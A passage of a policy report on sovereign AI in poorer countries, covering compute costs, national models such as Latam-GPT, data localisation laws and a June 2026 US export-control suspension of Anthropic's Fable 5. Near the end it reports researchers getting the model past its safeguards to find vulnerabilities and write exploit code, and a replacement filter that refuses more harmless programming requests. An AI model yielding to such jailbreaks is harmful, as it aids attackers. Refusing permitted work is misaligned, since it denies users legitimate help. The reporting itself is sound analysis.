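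The estimates cover only chips, other computer parts, duty and electricity. They leave out staff, buildings, data collection, failed training runs and the cost of running the finished model. However, they also count the full price of the chips toward a single model, which overstates its cost if the country reuses them. India's experience suggests that a realistic budget is larger. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters on 4,096 H100s for roughly $30 million.

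### Hosting the finished model

A trained model has to stay loaded in the memory of chips that are always on. Latam-GPT's parameters alone take up about 140 gigabytes, according to a copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. An H100 chip usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two and in practice more. Renting four at $5 an hour each would cost about $175,000 a year, nearly half of what Florez estimates for the training run. That pays for one copy of the model, which can answer only a limited number of people at once, so a popular service would need many copies.

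A computing centre continues to cost money after the equipment is bought. Participants at the Cape Town workshop stressed that researchers also need storage, technical support and training. People who can provide this support and training are scarce in poorer countries, and grants often pay for equipment more readily than for salaries.

### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a joint project led by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. Chile is a high-income country, but the model also serves much poorer ones. More than 75 institutions helped gather text from 20 countries, because Latin American names, dialects and customs are rare in global web collections. A report carried by SpaceDaily puts the cost at $550,000, mostly paid by CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America. That figure probably doesn't include all the time contributed by the institutions that gathered the text.

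The Latam-GPT team trained the first version of the model on Amazon's cloud. Later versions are meant to use a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, according to IntelliNews's *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. In December 2026, Cooperativa's radio programme *Congreso Futuro* (2026) still described the university's computing centre as yet to be installed. Chile leads a regional AI index for the fourth time but has only 2.1 percent of Latin America's AI chips, according to Nogales (2026) in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*. In *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, Corvalán (2026) reports the index's warning that the region's AI strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

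CENIA released Latam-GPT in June 2026 without any test results. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, by a language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov, compared it with its Llama base and Google's newer and smaller Gemma 4. Latam-GPT got 39.5 percent of questions about Latin American culture right, compared with 37.6 percent for Llama and 31.3 percent for Gemma. But on a general reasoning test in Spanish, it scored 45.8, well below Llama's 61.5 and Gemma's 82.9.

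The model gained two percentage points in local knowledge but lost almost 16 in general reasoning. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new material. Florez's team knew about the problem and tried to limit it by adjusting how fast the model learned and mixing in older material. The blogger concludes that the project's text collection and cultural test may stay useful longer than the model, because developers can use them to improve any future model. The results support that view, because the gain was small compared with the loss and a newer base model would have started far ahead.

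Early use also seems low. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads, though one download can serve many people. Zecchetto (2026), in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*, reports that CENIA's new director plans another version of the model. In November 2026 Chile's government signed an agreement with OpenAI to support the use of AI in public administration.

### Cape Town's shared cluster

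The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town is building a computing cluster for universities with British and Canadian public funding. The *Africa Compute Initiative* page of IDRC, the Canadian funder, lists a total of 8.4 million Canadian dollars (roughly US$6 million) over three years. This appears to include the $4.2 million infrastructure grant in the CNAS index. In March 2026 the university expected the cluster to be running within 12 months, with about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third year.

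The plan addresses several common causes of failure. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) says that four new staff will join a team that already runs ilifu, a research cloud with more than 600 active users and the same underlying software as the planned system. Demand is also clear, because the university's existing cluster has more work than it can handle.

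Solar panels should produce 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, enough to run only about 20 H100s at full power, not counting cooling. Funding after the three-year grant ends is more uncertain, though the university hopes to cover some costs by charging companies.

### Ghana's computing centre

Ghana's plan is much more ambitious. In April 2026, President John Mahama announced $250 million for a national AI computing centre and $20 million to carry out the country's AI strategy (Ghana's Information Services Department, *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*). The investment is also meant to support a national language model (Ghanamma, *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana*, 2026).

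Tech Labari's *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center. The Details Are Scarce* pointed out that the government had announced the centre without saying whether the money would come from loans, private partners or development banks, or what kind of machines it would buy. Ghana recently needed a bailout from the International Monetary Fund, so a large loan would strain its finances.

In October Ghana's technology minister, Sam George, said that the government was still in procurement and that the first phase would take two years, according to Ghanamma's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026). On 2 November he announced that work had begun, according to Ghanamma's *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (2026).

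### How far this is from the frontier

At $42,900 per installed H100, Cape Town's infrastructure grant would buy about 100 chips and Chile's supercomputer budget about 105. Ghana's $250 million would buy at most 5,800, with nothing left for a building or power. *Elon Musk acelera Colossus 2* (Jofré, 2026) reports that Musk's company xAI already runs about 550,000 newer and faster chips at a single site, Colossus 2, and could add 660,000 more by the end of 2026. Even if each chip now at Colossus 2 ran at only 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, together they could in principle do all of Latam-GPT's continued training in about 13 minutes.

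These national centres can adapt models, run them and train researchers. They can't train a frontier model.

### Water, energy and emissions

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates the water use and emissions of the 1,024-chip cluster in four countries, assuming evaporative cooling and an ordinary, fairly inefficient building. Water use depends on climate and cooling technology, while emissions depend mostly on how the country generates electricity.

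| Country | Water per year (million litres) | CO₂ per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

The Emirati figure is about what 940 people would use in a year at 100 litres a day. Immersion cooling, which keeps the servers in a special liquid, would cut it to 0.57 million litres. A single cluster of this size would therefore use a modest amount of water for most smaller states, though it could still matter in a town with a shortage. India's 271 data centres together used roughly 150 billion litres in 2024, about 6,500 times as much as the modelled cluster would use there.

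Emissions are harder to avoid, because a government can choose its cooling system but can't quickly replace its power stations. The same work would emit only 412 tonnes a year in Sweden. Renting computing abroad can therefore be much cleaner, but Kenya, which gets most of its power from geothermal, hydro and wind, would emit about as much as the 1,647 tonnes estimated for a data centre in Oregon. Diesel backup generators, common where the grid is unreliable, emit two to three times as much per unit of electricity as the dirtiest national grids.

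These are rough estimates for hypothetical clusters. They assume that the machines draw peak power all year, which overstates consumption at an underused centre, and that the buildings are equally inefficient in every country, including Sweden.

The type of project matters even more than the location. In the paper's comparison, a frontier training run on 25,000 chips for 90 days uses 68,850 megawatt-hours, while training a national model on 4,096 chips uses 3,760. Fine-tuning a small model on eight chips for a week uses 1.7 megawatt-hours and about 3,400 litres of water. The gap is probably wider now, since Colossus 2 has 22 times as many chips as the paper's frontier example.

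### Sharing computers across borders

Countries can address several of these problems by sharing a computing centre. They can put it where power is clean and cheap, hire one team of engineers instead of several and keep the chips in use more of the time. The African Union's AI strategy favours shared regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems. Africa has only about 15,000 AI chips, so dividing them among many small centres would leave most countries with too few to train much.

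Cape Town's design lets researchers at partner institutions log in with their own university's credentials. Those with unreliable internet can prepare jobs offline, then send them and collect the results when they have a connection. In Kigali, the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation plans to give African researchers access to computing power, according to ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa’s AI compute gap*. The foundation's seed money comes from Cassava Technologies, which is also building AI data centres in five countries with Nvidia. CENIA's new director wants a similar network of centres in Latin America.

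Sharing machines requires rules about who gets to use them. At the Cape Town workshop, the statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed several meanings of fairness, including equal shares of computing power, equal waiting times and extra help for underrepresented groups, and noted that they can conflict. The country that hosts a regional centre also controls it, so its neighbours would still depend on a foreign state, though perhaps one they trust more than a distant superpower.

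In August 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) announced pilots of another approach with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation whose technology runs software across many independently owned computers instead of one company's cloud. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that UNDP planned to choose five countries within about a month, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each government proposes a problem to solve. One possible project would use AI to analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps control of the data.

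The pilots build on DFINITY's work in Pakistan, where the government says several applications are already live. The pilots are a cheap way to test public services, but they don't provide the large clusters needed to train models. A government that builds its services on DFINITY's tools also takes on a new supplier. UNDP plans to judge the pilots on factors including cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. A government handling patients' scans would also want independent tests of security and of how accurately the AI reads the scans.

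## Laws and projects that keep data under national control

Governments most want to control data such as the medical scans in UNDP's possible pilot. Data sovereignty means a state's legal and practical control over data about its people and institutions. Many governments pursue it through data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. A government may also want to control which countries' courts can demand the data, who can read it and who profits from it.

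Yew and colleagues note that Indigenous nations in Canada began to assert data sovereignty in 1998, and that their principles list ownership, control, access and possession separately. Companies that sell sovereign AI tend to be less careful about these distinctions. Belli observes that they frame sovereign AI around infrastructure and localisation, which they can supply by building a data centre.

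### A health ministry on a foreign-owned cloud

Suppose a country's health ministry keeps patient records with an American cloud company that has a data centre in the capital. National law requires health data to stay in the country. The ministry also uses the company's AI service to summarise records for doctors.

| What the ministry wants to control | What the localisation rule achieves | What else the ministry needs |
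|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Keeps them on machines in the country, unless the law allows copies abroad | A contract that covers backups and the AI service |
| Whose law reaches them | Gives local courts and inspectors access to the building, but doesn't stop American courts from giving the company orders | A provider outside American jurisdiction |
| Who can read them | Very little, because engineers may be able to log in from abroad | Encryption keys that only the ministry holds, and limits on remote access |
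| Who profits from them | Nothing | Contract terms on reuse, model training and payment |

Encryption helps most with records that nobody is using. If the ministry alone has the key, the company can hand over only scrambled data. But an AI service normally has to unscramble a record before summarising it, so the ministry gives up some of that protection whenever it uses the service.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

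The CLOUD Act of March 2018 is the most important American law here. It ended a dispute over Microsoft's refusal to hand over data from a server in Ireland for a drugs investigation. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress passed the act while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then declared the dispute moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

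Providers must now disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether or not it is in the United States, so a provider cannot refuse because the data is in the ministry's local data centre. *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) sets out several conditions that an American prosecutor must still meet to get a patient's record. American courts must have jurisdiction over the company, as they clearly do if its headquarters are in the United States. To get the contents of a file, the prosecutor must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a specific crime. The warrant must describe the data sought, and bulk collection is not allowed.

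If local law forbids the disclosure, the prosecutor can narrow the request or ask the other government for help. The prosecutor can also insist on disclosure, and the Justice Department then expects American courts to weigh both countries' interests. NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act* notes that the CLOUD Act created a procedure for providers to challenge warrants for data about foreigners abroad. The procedure applies only where the other country has a special agreement with the United States. The Act left American practice on business customers' data unchanged, according to Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act*.

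This Act is therefore unlikely to be used to obtain a whole national health database, but it could be used to obtain a particular politician's or suspect's file. The department is describing its own powers, and its assurances cover only criminal investigations, not the work of intelligence agencies, which operate under other laws.

The department lists Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru among the countries that, like the United States, claim the power to demand data stored abroad. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* applies to foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. The United States is better able to enforce such claims because it can put pressure on a company's headquarters, which Kenya usually can't do.

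Smaller states also have trouble getting data from American companies. Many companies refuse direct orders from foreign police, who must then ask the American government for legal assistance, a process that can take many months. A CLOUD Act agreement lets foreign police order data directly from the companies when investigating serious crimes, but only if the US Attorney General certifies that their country protects privacy and civil liberties. The US Justice Department warned that leaving the problem unsolved would encourage data localisation.

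### The rules in Kenya

Kenya's data protection law lets a minister require local processing of data that matters to the state's strategic interests. The *Data Protection (General) Regulations* apply this requirement to civil registration, elections, public finances, basic education, and primary and secondary health care, among other things. An organisation handling such data must process it in a data centre in Kenya or store at least one working copy there. AWS's *Guidance on understanding the Data Protection Act, 2019 requirements* tells Amazon's cloud customers they must do both, which is stricter than the regulations require. Under the regulations alone, a ministry could process its health records in Ireland as long as it kept a working copy in Kenya.

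Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023) calls health data "a strategic national asset" and creates an agency to build a national health information system. According to *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026), the Act also requires health data to stay in the country, with narrow exceptions such as for patients who travel abroad for treatment. The Act's legal standing is unclear. *Country's digital health platforms failing patients* (The Star, 2025) reported that a court had declared it unconstitutional, but Munga and Mosero still treated it as binding in March 2026.

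Kenya enforces its data laws. By March 2026 its data protection office had handled more than 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026). The best-known case involved Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, which had scanned about 300,000 Kenyans to build a digital identity system. The authorities suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 a court ordered it to delete the data.

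### Vietnam, Nigeria and the African Union

Vietnam supervises data transfers abroad closely, but mostly after they begin. Under a law in force since January 2026, an organisation that sends personal data abroad must file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting. The requirement also covers anyone who uses a foreign platform to process data collected in Vietnam (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025, *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime*). A hospital whose staff regularly paste patient notes into a foreign chatbot would therefore have to file an assessment.

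The ministry then has 15 days to judge the assessment, but organisations can transfer the data without waiting for approval, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the transfer rules is 5 percent of the previous year's turnover or 3 billion dong (about $115,000), whichever is higher. The 5 percent limit therefore applies only to organisations with turnover above roughly $2.3 million.

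As of January 2026, Vietnam also required local storage of users' personal information and of data they create, including account names, IP addresses and the times they use a service, under a 2022 cybersecurity decree. A separate Data Law covers non-personal data as well. It provides for a national data centre and a combined national database, which are meant to help government agencies share data.

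The ministry can inspect a company's data transfers every year and carry out extra inspections, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Protection & Privacy 2027* (2026). Compliance is still poor. The ministry found 80 percent of the assessments it received substandard, according to Bao Hoa's *Businesses face tightened personal data protection requirements* (2026). The decree that specifies penalties for each type of violation was still a draft in spring 2026.

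Nigeria's data protection rules focus on the conditions for transferring data abroad. Under a directive in force since September 2025, personal data can leave the country if the destination protects it adequately, the parties use an approved legal instrument or another lawful basis applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria*. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria* explains that the directive and a 2023 Act now make up the country's whole data protection framework. The transfer rules apply only until the regulator issues dedicated regulations, according to IAPP's *From principles to practice*, so companies can't yet be sure what the permanent rules will require.

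The African Union's Data Policy Framework, which member states endorsed in 2022, is non-binding guidance. It encourages governments to align their laws so that data can move around the continent with safeguards. This alignment would matter a great deal for the shared regional computing centres that the Union also favours. Without it, a Kenyan hospital that wanted to train a model on the Cape Town cluster might be allowed to use the machines but not to send its patients' records there.

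### Kenya's health agreement with the United States

In late 2025 Kenya became the first African country to sign a health agreement under the Trump administration's new global health strategy. The five-year, $1.6 billion deal gave American officials access to national health information systems and provided for sharing genetic and pathogen data. Kenya's government promised that only aggregated, anonymous data would leave the country. Munga and Mosero reply that people have repeatedly linked supposedly anonymous hospital data to named individuals. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (2025) raises a similar concern about genetic data.

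The data-sharing agreement declared Kenya the owner of the data and gave Kenyan law priority over American law in any conflict, according to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). But the Consumer Federation of Kenya argued in court that Kenyan judges and regulators would have no power to recall or oversee the data once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). This is a good objection, because a clause about governing law does little if no Kenyan official can inspect the computers.

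The High Court suspended the deal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal let it go ahead in October 2026, partly because a longer suspension could have disrupted treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On 8 December 2026 the High Court annulled both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement with immediate effect. The judge found that the government had failed to ensure public participation, transparency and accountability, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). The ruling therefore concerned how the government made the deal, and does not appear to settle whether sharing the data would have broken Kenya's storage rules.

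### Who profits from the data

Critics of the Kenyan deal also argue more broadly that foreign companies extract data from poorer countries. People there supply speech recordings, texts and medical records, and label the data. The companies use it to train models, keep the models and sell access to them, sometimes to the same countries. The suppliers get a single payment, or nothing if a company collected their text from the public web.

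Munga and Mosero apply this argument to health. They warn that Kenyan data could be used to train AI models or develop drugs without Kenya being guaranteed a share of the products or income. Mosero, a former deputy data commissioner of Kenya, helped develop the laws that the two defend. They write that the Kenya–US health agreement did not explicitly forbid such uses of pathogen data, whereas *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* finds that it expressly bans using data for anything outside the agreed purposes. Even if the ban is clear, someone would have to be able to check compliance.

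Other governments have raised similar objections. Zimbabwe rejected its health agreement over data sharing. Zambia delayed signing, reportedly because it would have had to share data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid. But better terms are possible. Senegal's version states that the United States gets no access to private patient data and that Senegalese law governs data protection.

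The extraction argument is strongest for rare, commercially valuable data, such as samples of a new virus. It is weaker for everyday language, because training a foreign model on a recording doesn't use the recording up, and speakers of a neglected language may benefit if the model works in their language.

Localisation is a poor remedy in either case. A foreign company could train a model in Nairobi and take its parameters abroad, even if every recording stayed in Kenya. Vietnam exempts lawfully published personal data from its transfer assessments, so localisation there does little to keep public text from foreign developers. Storage rules also do not raise the pay of people who label data.

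Licences can also set a price, limit reuse and require something in return. Malawi's National Language Data Trust, which licenses its Chichewa recordings, has a legal basis for setting such terms. The World Health Organization's planned system for sharing pathogens similarly includes rules on how countries that provide samples share in the benefits.

### What localisation costs

The World Bank's objection about lost scale applies to localisation rules as well as to national AI projects. If ten small countries each require local processing, a company that could have served them all from one data centre must build or rent capacity in each country, or leave the smallest markets.

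Estimates of the effect on whole economies are old and uncertain. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, modelled data rules that several governments had proposed or adopted. It estimated that the rules would reduce GDP by 1.7 percent in Vietnam, 0.5 percent in Indonesia and 0.1 percent in India. Those figures cover privacy and security rules as well as localisation, and they predate today's AI industry, so they are a weak guide to what a narrow rule for health records would cost now.

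The effect of a rule also depends on its design. Kenya's option of keeping one local copy requires extra storage but no second set of AI chips. Vietnam exempts many small companies from the transfer assessment unless they handle sensitive data or data on 100,000 people or more. It also requires businesses that process personal data as a service, including with AI, to have a licence. The person in charge of processing must be a Vietnamese citizen who lives permanently in the country. Small foreign suppliers may find this hard to arrange.

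### Logs, test data and evidence of harm

Data laws can also limit what a country shares about unsafe AI. Investigators often need usage logs, which record what people asked a model and how it answered. In Vietnam, these logs probably count as sensitive data, because that category includes records of how people use online services. The cybersecurity decree requires companies to keep some of this information in the country. It does not ban them from sending a copy abroad, but the transfer generally requires an impact assessment.

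State agencies are exempt from filing an assessment, as are individuals who send their own data and anyone dealing with an emergency that threatens life, health or property. A user could therefore send a dangerous chatbot conversation to a foreign developer, and a government testing institute could share its logs. Scientific research is not exempt, so a university that wanted to share similar data would normally have to file an assessment. It has 60 days to file, so it could send an urgent warning first, though the ministry can suspend transfers that may harm national security.

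Kenya's general data protection law is more flexible. It allows transfers for reasons of public interest, for legal claims, to protect someone's vital interests or with the person's consent, though the data commissioner can still prohibit or suspend a transfer (section reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Data Protection*, 2019). The Digital Health Act makes medical data harder to export. If an AI system recommended a dangerous dose, the developer might need the patient's record to find out why, and the Act's narrow exceptions don't obviously cover that.

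Some Kenyan rules help preserve evidence. An organisation can refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, or for research that the erasure would seriously impair. If a company has ignored a known breach abroad and obstructed investigators, the government can also order it to keep data in Kenya. In Nigeria, testing institutes could seek approval for a data transfer instrument before they start working with foreign partners, so they don't have to find a legal basis for the transfer during an emergency.

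Existing channels for police cooperation are poorly suited to sharing AI safety information. CLOUD Act agreements cover only serious crime, and mutual legal assistance is too slow for a warning about a faulty model.

Privacy laws rarely stop test questions, overall scores and general descriptions of a failure from leaving the country, because these usually contain no personal data. Vietnam's Data Law, however, also restricts non-personal data that the state classes as "core" or "important", which might well include results showing that an AI model can break into the national power grid.

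For both incident reports and joint tests, the simplest solution is often to keep the personal data in the country. A foreign institute can send its test to local staff, who run it on the logs there and return only scores and examples rewritten to remove personal details. This requires trained staff, and it works badly when the removed details caused the failure.

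## Dependence on foreign models and what happens when access is cut

A country can keep its data at home and still rely on foreign companies to process it. In CNAS's index of more than 170 national infrastructure and model projects, over three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the index's two editions. Some of that rise may reflect greater independence, but projects can also have foreign partners they don't disclose.

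This dependence matters more for some imports than for others. Chips already installed in a national data centre will keep running whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but an online service can stop within hours.

### What suppliers control at each layer

| Layer | What the supplier or its government can do | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or delay a sale, change software licence terms, withhold parts and updates | The chips already installed |
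| Cloud | Close an account, raise prices, withdraw a service | Data and models it has copied elsewhere |
| Open-weight models | Stop publishing new versions, or publish them on stricter terms | Every version it has downloaded, if it has machines to run them |
| API access | End the service, change the model or its safeguards, raise prices | Its own records of past use |

Governments control chips mainly at the point of sale. American export controls, for example, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Ghana was still buying equipment in October 2026, so a refusal to sell could delay its whole centre. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, which exposes those projects to American export policy. Government pressure works more slowly once the chips arrive, but buyers still need software, spare parts and, after about four years, replacement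 chips.

The rules can also change between planning a centre and opening it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), and the Trump administration rolled it back. A later president could bring back a similar rule during the life of a centre that a government is planning now.

A cloud provider can cut off access faster than a chip supplier can, even if its data centre is in the country. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, points out that American export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, not to the server's location. An American company's data centre in Lagos may give Nigerian users faster service, but it could still be subject to an order from the US government. A locally owned cloud is better protected, though it probably runs on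 American chips.

A company that provides a model through an API can change the product without ending the service. When the American company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts at misuse. A ministry whose rules forbade such retention could not have used the model.

Open weights are different because the customer holds the model itself. The weights are a large file, and once a ministry has copied them to its own machines, the model runs without contacting its developer. The developer can sue someone who breaks the licence, but it cannot shut the model off or delete the file, and a popular model soon has copies in many countries.

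Downloaded weights protect a country from a sudden loss of service much better than from falling behind, because the developer can't improve a copy that someone else is running. The model doesn't know about events after its training, and its flaws remain until local engineers fix them or replace it. Latam-GPT's Llama base, for example, was far behind Google's newer and smaller Gemma 4 in general reasoning. A country can switch to a newer base only while some company keeps publishing good models for free, and it must then repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

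### Which models national projects build on

Only 25 of the roughly 63 model projects in the CNAS index disclose which existing model they use. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of those 25. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second, according to CNAS. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American.

A growing number of governments avoid building on foreign models. CNAS links this to fear of losing access to foreign providers, and says that models trained from scratch now make up about 40 percent of all model projects. That looks slightly high, since the 21 such models it counts would be a third of 63 projects. About 17 projects seem not to disclose whether they used a base model or trained from scratch. If researchers found a serious flaw in Llama, they could warn at least 14 national projects that build on it, but they wouldn't know how many of those 17 also do.

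Chinese models were largely absent from these projects before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on an unpublished 01.AI model. If so, Kazakhstan depends on one company's cooperation, unlike Uganda, which uses a public model.

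### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

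Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story, cites an official as saying that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the models back. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

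Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the same day that all its other models were still available. A customer in Nairobi or Dhaka could go back to an older Claude model or use a competitor's.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. The official who spoke to Axios said another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

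Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit. If those tests were fair, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models.

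Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. But the government has not published evidence of a more serious jailbreak, and Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, some of them foreign.

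Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Lutnick also attached conditions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

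### How governments responded

European politicians reacted within hours. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. A European Commission spokesman said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". The Commission had already published a package of laws and investment for that purpose on 3 June, nine days before the order.

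Britain and the EU also asked Washington for exemptions. Reports at the time suggested Washington would reject Britain's request, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

Among lower-income governments, India's response is the best documented. The Indian government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend ways to become more self-reliant. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar), citing the *Economic Times*, reports that the results could lead to a larger national AI programme or a new one. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a public debate that went further, with proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open-source models.

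African governments were mostly not involved. Abdillahi writes that they learned of the order from the news on Monday morning, three days after Anthropic received it. In Nigeria, Akinniyi, an expert outside government, told BusinessDay that questions about where data is stored and whose law governs it belong in cabinet meetings and national-security councils, not only in technology departments.

The response was quiet partly because hardly anyone in these countries had lost anything yet. Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Abdillahi, who considers the order a serious warning, accepts that few institutions anywhere relied on the model yet.

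### What the case proves

The case shows that the American government can, both legally and in practice, cut off foreign users of a leading model within hours and without warning, which was only a theoretical risk before June. A smaller state has no obvious way to appeal.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, older models kept working, and American customers lost access too. It therefore does not show that Washington would single out a poorer country, or how badly a ministry would suffer if it lost a model it had used for years.

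Everyone lost access to Fable 5 under the order because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, a similar order would not affect American customers, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift it. A milder order could instead limit foreigners to a weaker product. Abdillahi recalls that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies sold deliberately weakened security software abroad. African countries benefited when those restrictions ended, but they had little to do with it. The restrictions were lifted after open-source alternatives spread, European governments jointly opposed them and American companies wanted the sales.

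It is harder to tell whether the June order changed anyone's plans. CNAS's data end in June, at most 18 days after the order, which left governments little time to announce new projects. The surge in projects and the growth in models trained from scratch both began long before the order. The index's mid-2026 totals therefore cannot show a reaction to it.

There is little later evidence. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), which draws partly on conversations with officials at a UN summit in Geneva, reported in late July that the order had strengthened an existing shift towards independence from the United States. Two of those officials described cautious plans. Tanzania is developing a sovereign model on which local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon is using a mainframe from the American company IBM to test a small model for civil servants, trained on government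 data.

In November an Indonesian deputy minister stressed the importance of AI sovereignty (Prayoga, 2026, *Wamen Nezar*), but officials in many countries were making similar speeches before June. Work on Ghana's computing centre began the same month, but the centre had been announced in April. Chile, though a richer country, moved closer to an American supplier by signing its agreement with OpenAI. India's review is the clearest case of a government changing course, and none of the smaller states discussed here is known to have changed a budget or cancelled a contract because of the order.

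### Preparing for another cut-off

Abdillahi considers four ways for African countries to protect themselves: requiring AI companies to host models locally, turning to non-American suppliers, building shared African capacity, and negotiating over access as a bloc. Local hosting wouldn't stop an American order to cut access, and requiring it may keep some companies out of the market. Relying on Chinese suppliers would create a new dependence. Shared capacity could take five to ten years to build. She puts collective negotiation first because it is the only option that could take effect as quickly as access could be cut.

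This order of priorities is reasonable, but the June case gives little reason to expect much from negotiation. If Britain, a close ally whose own AI institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, was unlikely to get an exemption, an African bloc would probably struggle too. A bloc might have more success securing promises in advance, when it agrees to buy American technology. These could include a notice period for hospitals and other essential services.

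A ministry can also prepare on its own by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup. Running a model of Latam-GPT's size on rented chips all year would cost about $175,000. Renting chips only for regular tests would cost far less, but the ministry would have to find chips in an emergency, possibly when many other customers were looking too. It would also have to check beforehand that the backup does the job well enough, because switching a hospital to a weaker model overnight could be more dangerous than going without a model for a few days.

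### The American export programme

In July 2025, President Trump created a programme to promote sales of American AI to other countries. Groups of American companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. US officials then offer the approved packages to foreign buyers as what the Department of Commerce calls a "menu".

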